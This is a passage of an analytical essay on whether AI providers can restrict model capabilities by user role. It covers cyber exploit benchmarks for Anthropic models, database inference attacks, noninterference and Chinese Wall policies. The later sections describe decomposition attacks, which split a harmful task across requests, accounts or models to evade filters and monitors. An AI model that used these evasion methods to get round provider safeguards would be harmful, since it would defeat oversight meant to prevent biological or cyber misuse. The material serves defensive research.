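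Suppose an office sends each correctly labeled photo to one of four clerks at random, and every wrongly labeled photo to a fifth. From the label alone, all five clerks are equally likely, so the best guess is right 20% of the time. From the label and the representation together, the best guess is right 25% of the time for correctly labeled photos and always right for the others. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%, twice what the label alone gives.

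The limit can disappear when a fixed rule determines the label. If a service needs to know only whether a number is even, the user's device can send "yes" or "no", which reveals nothing beyond the label. Stadler and colleagues prove that a representation with γ = 0 always exists in such cases, though training may not find it. When labels are uncertain, a representation can have γ = 0 only if it contains no information about the photo and is therefore useless.

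They also tested the trade-off on about 13,000 face photos, using 12 attributes such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup". They trained a network to predict one attribute, then trained an attacker to guess another from the network's last layer. For every task, at least one other attribute became easier to guess by a larger factor than the attribute the network was trained to predict. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiles also made it easier to guess whether the person was white.

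When researchers trained the network to hide whichever attribute leaked most, that attribute leaked less, but another attribute's leakage then exceeded the network's utility.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns information about an input. It places no limit on what a set of parameters can leave out, so it doesn't prove that a model's capabilities are inseparable. Stadler and colleagues consider a user who hides facts about their own data from a service, whereas the provider of a partitioned model hides the model's knowledge from a user. The provider cares whether the model can add useful virology to its reply to the security team. It doesn't matter to the provider whether the model's internal signals reveal that the prompt mentions a virus, because the team already knows what is in its own prompt.

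The theorem also guarantees only that some attribute leaks, and that attribute may be as unimportant as a clerk's name. A provider that wants to restrict four domains doesn't need to hide every attribute. The censoring experiment is mildly encouraging for such a provider, because the network did become better at hiding the attribute it was trained to hide.

The result would apply more directly if a provider sent a model's internal signals to a customer's computer. Suppose a hospital's model reads a full patient record and sends signals meant to reveal only whether the patient needs an appointment. If that judgement is uncertain, useful signals must also make something else about the record easier to guess. The hospital could avoid this by sending only the final decision.

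### Cyber ability without cyber training

No theorem settles which capabilities can be cleanly separated, so the best evidence about shared skills comes from large models. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the model's cybersecurity capabilities had emerged from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, without explicit training. The same improvements made the model better at both fixing and exploiting software flaws.

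Outsiders can't check that account of the training, but later models fit it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* explains that the company intentionally avoided training both Opus 4.8 and its successor, Opus 5, on cyber tasks. If cyber ability depended mainly on such training, it should have changed little between the two models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports these results with the safeguards off:

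| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source software: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox browser: working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Chrome's V8 engine: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Simulated multi-stage attacks: success rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

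Opus 5 produced about six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Anthropic concludes that any cyber skill in Opus 5 probably came from the model's general improvement. This is good evidence that a developer can't keep a model's hacking ability from improving just by not training it on hacking.

The Opus 5 case doesn't show that data filtering would fail, because avoiding cyber tasks is a much weaker measure than removing every text about security. Opus 5 learned from public web pages, which include detailed discussions of software flaws. A model that had never read about an attack technique would have to invent it, and nobody has yet measured how often a model as capable as Opus 5 could do that.

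The table also shows a gap between finding flaws and exploiting them. In the test on open-source software, the lowest score is for making a program crash. Higher scores require the model to write to memory it shouldn't be able to change, then to choose what it writes and where, and finally to take control of the program. Opus 5 found flaws in almost as many targets as Mythos 5 but took control of fewer than a third as many. Mythos 5.1, a newer model, was also substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the cyber evaluations Anthropic reported.

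Exploitation may be a longer task that exposes smaller differences in general ability, rather than a separate skill that a developer could leave out while keeping the ability to find flaws. Suppose building an exploit takes ten steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish about 60% of exploits, while one that does so 90% of the time will finish only about 35%. If that explains the gap, the next general improvement could close much of it without any cyber training.

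The results in biology are similar but less informative. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 7.7 percentage points at predicting how changes in a protein's sequence affect its function, and by 10.2 points on an organic chemistry test. These skills are useful for designing both medicines and harmful agents. Anthropic doesn't claim to have left biology out of Opus 5's training, so the gains could have come partly from training on biology.

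### Trying to hold back one ability

According to ITPro, Anthropic said it also experimented during Claude Opus 4.7's training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other abilities. The company released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after announcing the limited release of Mythos Preview.

In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi summarised the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, although its overall capabilities had advanced. A successful selective reduction of cyber ability would produce roughly this pattern, but so would general gains that were too small, or of the wrong kind, to improve hacking.

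Comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6 can't separate these explanations, because the two models probably differed in many other ways. A proper test would train the same model twice, once with the reduction and once without, and compare the results on cyber tasks and ordinary programming. It should also include an elicitation test.

The results for Opus 5 suggest that any such reduction might not last. Even if Anthropic did keep Opus 4.7 at the same level as its predecessor, it would have to repeat the work for each new model, and the general ability it was working against would be stronger each time.

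### Is partial separation enough?

A provider may not need a clean separation to prevent a harmful project, because it only has to withhold something the project can't do without. Suppose a project has five steps, and a person with the model's help has a 90% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all five is about 59%. If the provider withholds help with one step, and the person has only a 5% chance of completing it alone, the overall chance drops to about 3%. But if the person has a 50% chance of completing that step alone, the overall chance drops only to about 33%. The provider therefore has to withhold help with a step that is both necessary and hard to complete without the model.

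Anthropic has applied this reasoning to cybersecurity. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that the company was most worried about Mythos Preview's ability to turn flaws into working parts of an exploit and join those parts into a complete attack. A summary of the model's system card, *Section 3*, lists exploit development as high-risk dual use, which has only some harmless applications, and finding flaws as ordinary dual use, which has frequent harmless applications.

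Opus 5's safeguards draw a similar line. They let anyone look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, but block exploit writing and penetration testing (authorised attacks that test a system's security). They also block searches for flaws in compiled programs, which Anthropic associates more with attackers. Anthropic expects these classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's did. The distinction between source code and compiled programs is clever because it doesn't require the model to lose any skill. It relies on defenders usually having their own software's source code. But attackers can get the source code of open-source software too, so the rule doesn't separate them from defenders there.

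Virology suits partial separation fairly well. The provider could let the public ask about general biology, including how antibodies work, and reserve detailed laboratory methods for the virology laboratory. The most valuable part to withhold may be tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that researchers seldom write down. Wybitul cites a study in which leading models had more of this knowledge than 94% of expert virologists. If someone without training can't easily get that help elsewhere, withholding it could stop their project even though the model still explains the underlying biology. The restriction would inconvenience relatively few members of the public, since most don't need to troubleshoot a virus culture.

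Cybersecurity capabilities are less suited to partitioning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, and Anthropic published the institute's findings. The model completed one full attack in eight of ten attempts, about as well as Mythos 5, even though it is much worse at building exploits. The institute designs its networks with common weaknesses, such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may not need the exploits that Mythos 5 is better at building. The institute judged that Opus 5 could attack small, weakly secured company networks once it had access to them. The simulations had no active defenders, so they don't show that the model could do the same against a company with an alert security team.

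Letting the public use the model to find flaws but not to write exploits would therefore protect well-maintained systems more than neglected ones. It would also hinder beginners more than experts, who can write the exploit themselves once the model has found a flaw.

The access matrix for the three customers doesn't show this difference. It has the same "no" for virology in the security team's row and for cybersecurity in the laboratory's row. The security team's "no" can be close to literally true, because many details about viruses come from experiments that a model can't easily reconstruct. But the laboratory's researchers write software to analyse their data, and a core that is good enough to find mistakes in that software can also find security flaws in other people's. Withholding the cybersecurity module from the laboratory would reduce the model's specialist knowledge, but the provider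 would still need filters to stop staff from using the core to attack other systems.

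## Can permitted answers add up to a restricted capability?

Even if no single answer goes beyond a user's profile, several permitted answers can add up to a capability the provider meant to withhold. Database designers studied this problem in the 1970s, when they wanted to release statistics about groups of people without revealing anything about individuals.

Denning and Schlorer, in *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases*, call this the inference problem. (Other writers call it the aggregation problem.) In their example, an electrical engineering department has only one female professor. If the database releases the total salary of all the professors and the total for the male professors, anyone can find her salary by subtraction, although neither total reveals it alone.

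### Why refusing small groups doesn't work

Refusing questions about very small groups is not enough to protect an individual's data, as Denning, Denning and Schwartz showed in *The Tracker* with an invented college database of 12 people. Dodd is the only female computer science professor in the database, so subtracting the total salary of the other 11 people from the total for everyone would reveal hers. The database must therefore also refuse questions about very large groups.

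Suppose the database therefore answers only questions about groups of 2 to 10 people. Someone can still ask for these totals:

| Group | People | Total salary |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 7 | $104,000 |
| Women | 5 | $90,000 |
| Men and any female computer science professors | 8 | $119,000 |
| Women and any female computer science professors | 5 | $90,000 |

The first two totals add up to everyone's pay, $194,000. The last two add up to $209,000, because they count Dodd twice and everyone else once. The difference, $15,000, is Dodd's salary.

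Denning and colleagues call a group such as the men a general tracker, because it can be used to find the total for any group that the database blocks questions about. If a database of n people blocks questions about groups of fewer than k people or more than n − k, any group of between 2k and n − 2k people is a general tracker. To rule out such groups, k would have to be more than a quarter of n, and the database could then answer only questions about groups containing between a quarter and three quarters of the people. They concluded that such severe limits would make the database useless for statistics and still leave the records exposed.

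### Judging a question by what came before

Denning and Schlorer distinguish memoryless controls, which check each question alone, from audit-based controls, which compare it with a record of earlier questions. A priori controls, a third kind, determine which answers are safe before anyone asks. A filter that checks one request at a time is memoryless, while a monitor that checks a customer's whole history is audit-based. Removing a module resembles an a priori control, since the provider chooses in advance what the user can reach.

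One audit-based control blocks a question if the group it covers shares more than a few people with the group covered by an earlier question. This stops trackers but also most research. For example, once the database has reported the total for everyone, it can't report the total for men or for women.

Another control, the audit expert, is more selective. It records each answered question as a row of ones and zeros marking whose salaries were in the total. With three people, the total for everyone is (1, 1, 1) and the total for the first two is (1, 1, 0). Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (0, 0, 1), the third person's salary, so the software refuses whichever question comes second. The audit expert can still miss approximate disclosures. It also relies on the arithmetic of totals, and a model provider has no similar way to calculate what several answers about biology reveal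 together.

Before publishing a table, census agencies use cell suppression, which means removing a sensitive figure and enough harmless ones that nobody can work it out from the row and column totals. A model provider may have to do something similar. Withholding only a restricted fact may achieve little if the public version of the model can explain everything surrounding it. But withholding the surrounding facts hurts people who need them for other reasons.

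### Keeping one user from affecting another

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise meaning to the separation of users. Under their definition, called noninterference, one group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second group sees. To check this, take a record w of everyone's commands, and let w′ be the same record without the first group's commands. Every user u in the second group must then see the same thing in both cases:

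output to u after w = output to u after w′

Suppose the first group is the virology laboratory and the second is the public. If the hosted model's weights stay fixed, no conversation carries over between accounts, and the test holds the model's random choices fixed, then deleting the laboratory's requests does not change the public's answers. The condition can fail if the provider later trains the core on the laboratory's conversations, because the public may then receive virology from those conversations.

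A similar test works for a module that is switched off. The provider could replace every number in GRAM's virology module without changing any answer the public receives. This guarantee is exact for the module but doesn't cover any virology in the core.

Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address the aggregation problem, and they don't try to model what users learn outside the system. The person who worked out Dodd's salary did not violate noninterference. Noninterference also holds when a virologist and a member of the security team get permitted answers separately and then share them outside the system.

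### Letting past access limit future access

Financial firms already had a rule that takes account of what a person has learned. A market analyst who has seen one company's confidential plans must not advise its competitor. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) states this rule mathematically and, to enforce it, groups competing companies into "conflict of interest classes".

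A new analyst can open any company's files. Once she opens Oil Company A's files, she can no longer open Oil Company B's, though she can still open a bank's. If she had started with Oil Company B, she would have lost access to Oil Company A's files instead. The access matrix described earlier lists what each user may do, but this policy also needs a matrix of what each user has already opened. The system grants a request only if, for every file the user has opened before, the new file belongs to the same company or to a different conflict class.

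A model provider could use the same rule if a harmful project needed two specialised kinds of help that few legitimate users need together. A customer who had used one would lose access to the other. This is stricter than the role-based sessions described earlier, which let a consultant switch from her virology role to her cybersecurity role at noon even though she still remembers the morning's answers. But a wall would also stop her from doing her job if she needed both. A wall between different steps of growing and studying a virus would make the model almost useless to the laboratory.

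The system also records only what users have accessed through it, so someone who learned the first half of a subject from a textbook or another company's model looks like a new user. Brewer and Nash insist that the rule must apply to the person, because an analyst could otherwise open competitors' files by using a different program for each. A customer with two accounts could evade a model provider's rule in the same way.

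They also found that two people could get around the wall together. One analyst might copy Oil Company A's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read them. A second rule prevents this by restricting which files analysts can write to. A model provider can't impose such a rule on what its customers email to each other.

### Splitting a task between requests, accounts and models

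In a decomposition attack, someone divides a harmful task into requests that a model would answer individually, then combines the answers. Unlike a jailbreak, this can work even if every answer follows the provider's rules. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) found that answers gathered this way usually helped another model with questions about hazardous biology and chemistry more than a standard jailbreaking method did.

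They measured the help by comparing the second model's confidence in the correct answer before the exchange, p, with its confidence afterwards, q:

leakage = q × log(q / p)

If confidence rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 2. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the ratio is the same, but the leakage is only about 0.02, because the model is still almost certain to be wrong. Leakage measures the effect of a whole series of answers, while most safety tests only check whether each answer is acceptable.

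The answers can also come from different models. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers someone who has a weak model of their own and access to a stronger one with safeguards. They need the stronger model only for the parts the weak one can't do. Similarly, a customer without the virology module might take the virology questions to a competitor and use the partitioned model for everything else, and the provider would see only the questions sent to its own model.

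Two customers of the same provider can also pool their answers. If someone from the virology laboratory, with profile {1, 2}, works with someone from the security team, with profile {1, 3}, together they can get help with everything in {1, 2, 3}, even if the provider has never sold that profile. They might still fail at a task that needs both kinds of knowledge at every step, because passing text between two models is clumsier than using one model with both modules switched on, but the provider can't count on this.

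### What a provider can't see

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which comes from a different group than Permit, proves a limit on monitoring. Suppose three accounts each ask for one part of a project. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers. If the provider's records are identical in both cases, no monitor that relies on those records can tell which is true, however well it understands the requests.

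The provider can then stop attackers only by also refusing ordinary users who ask for the same things. If attackers don't retry and their requests can't be distinguished from ordinary ones, the lowest success rate the provider can force on them is

1 − B/D, or 0 if B is greater than D

B is the average number of ordinary requests that the provider refuses. Each harmful project has a part that ordinary users request least often, and D is the number of ordinary requests for that part, summed over all the projects.

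Suppose there is one harmful project with three parts, and ordinary users make 50, 80 and 20 requests for them. Blocking the third part always stops the project and refuses the fewest ordinary requests, so D is 20. If the provider instead tosses a coin to decide whether to block that part, it refuses 10 ordinary requests on average and stops the project half the time.

The limit is less severe if ordinary users keep using accounts the provider recognises while attackers use new ones. But attackers who can retry may learn what gets through. When Sun and colleagues tested ten defences on synthetic programming tasks, none reliably stopped such attackers while refusing no more than 1% of matching harmless requests. They built the traffic themselves and assumed that attackers could use accounts the provider couldn't link, so the tests don't show how often this happens in practice.

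### The price of each response

Wybitul's credential scheme refuses borderline questions unless the user has the right credential. He argues that decomposition attacks succeed because current systems answer these questions from anyone. Under his scheme, an attacker needs a real credential and can't rely on clever wording. Credentials should also help with the problem Sun and colleagues describe, by making legitimate users recognisable and new identities harder to obtain. Even a simple identity check leaves a trail that investigators can follow, which may deter some people.

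As before, people with a harmless question but no credential are refused. Wybitul accepts that a harmful project could consist entirely of parts that harmless work also needs. In that case, the provider must either require credentials for ordinary work or leave every part available. A few people with genuine credentials could still pool their answers.

Tracking a user's history can catch one account that collects all the parts of a project. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* argues that detection has to work this way, since the individual requests look harmless. But the provider then has to store what its customers write, which some of them can't accept, and decide how long to keep it. With a short history, the provider misses an attacker who spreads requests out over time, but with a long one it may flag a researcher who has asked about every part of a subject over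 a career.

The provider could instead limit the total amount each user learns about a restricted subject. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism that returns an empty answer with a probability that depends on how much the real answer could reveal in the worst case. This can limit the expected leakage over a fixed number of questions. However, they prove that any such limit makes the model less useful, because honest users often need the same information. The provider also has to estimate how much each answer reveals about every forbidden question. And if the limit applies to each account, a user can get around it by opening more accounts.

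To close that gap, the provider could link accounts through identity checks or payment details. This increases the risk of surveillance, and a mistake could combine two strangers' histories and make both look suspicious. Linking also breaks noninterference, since one person's request may fail because of what another person asked. Someone who noticed an unexpected refusal might infer that a colleague had been asking about the same subject. Even if the provider linked every person's accounts correctly, it would not know which people were working together.

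### Guarantees about a configuration

A partition by role can support a guarantee about one configuration of a model. The provider can establish which modules, documents and tools the public version uses, and can measure how well that version performs in a restricted domain after a given amount of fine-tuning. These checks don't show what people can assemble from the public version's answers over several months, with help from colleagues and other models.

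Removing a capability still has an advantage over filtering it when a user splits a task into several requests. If a filter hides virology that the model knows, each harmless-looking request may bring out another piece of it. If the virology is absent from the core, the user can assemble only what the core knows or can work out, however many requests they make. The protection depends on whether the missing knowledge is necessary for the task and hard to find elsewhere.

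A provider can investigate whether permitted answers add up to a restricted capability by giving testers a whole project instead of separate questions. One group would use the restricted configuration along with the search engines and other models that a real user would have, and a second group would use only the search engines and other models. The difference in their progress would show how much the restricted configuration had added.
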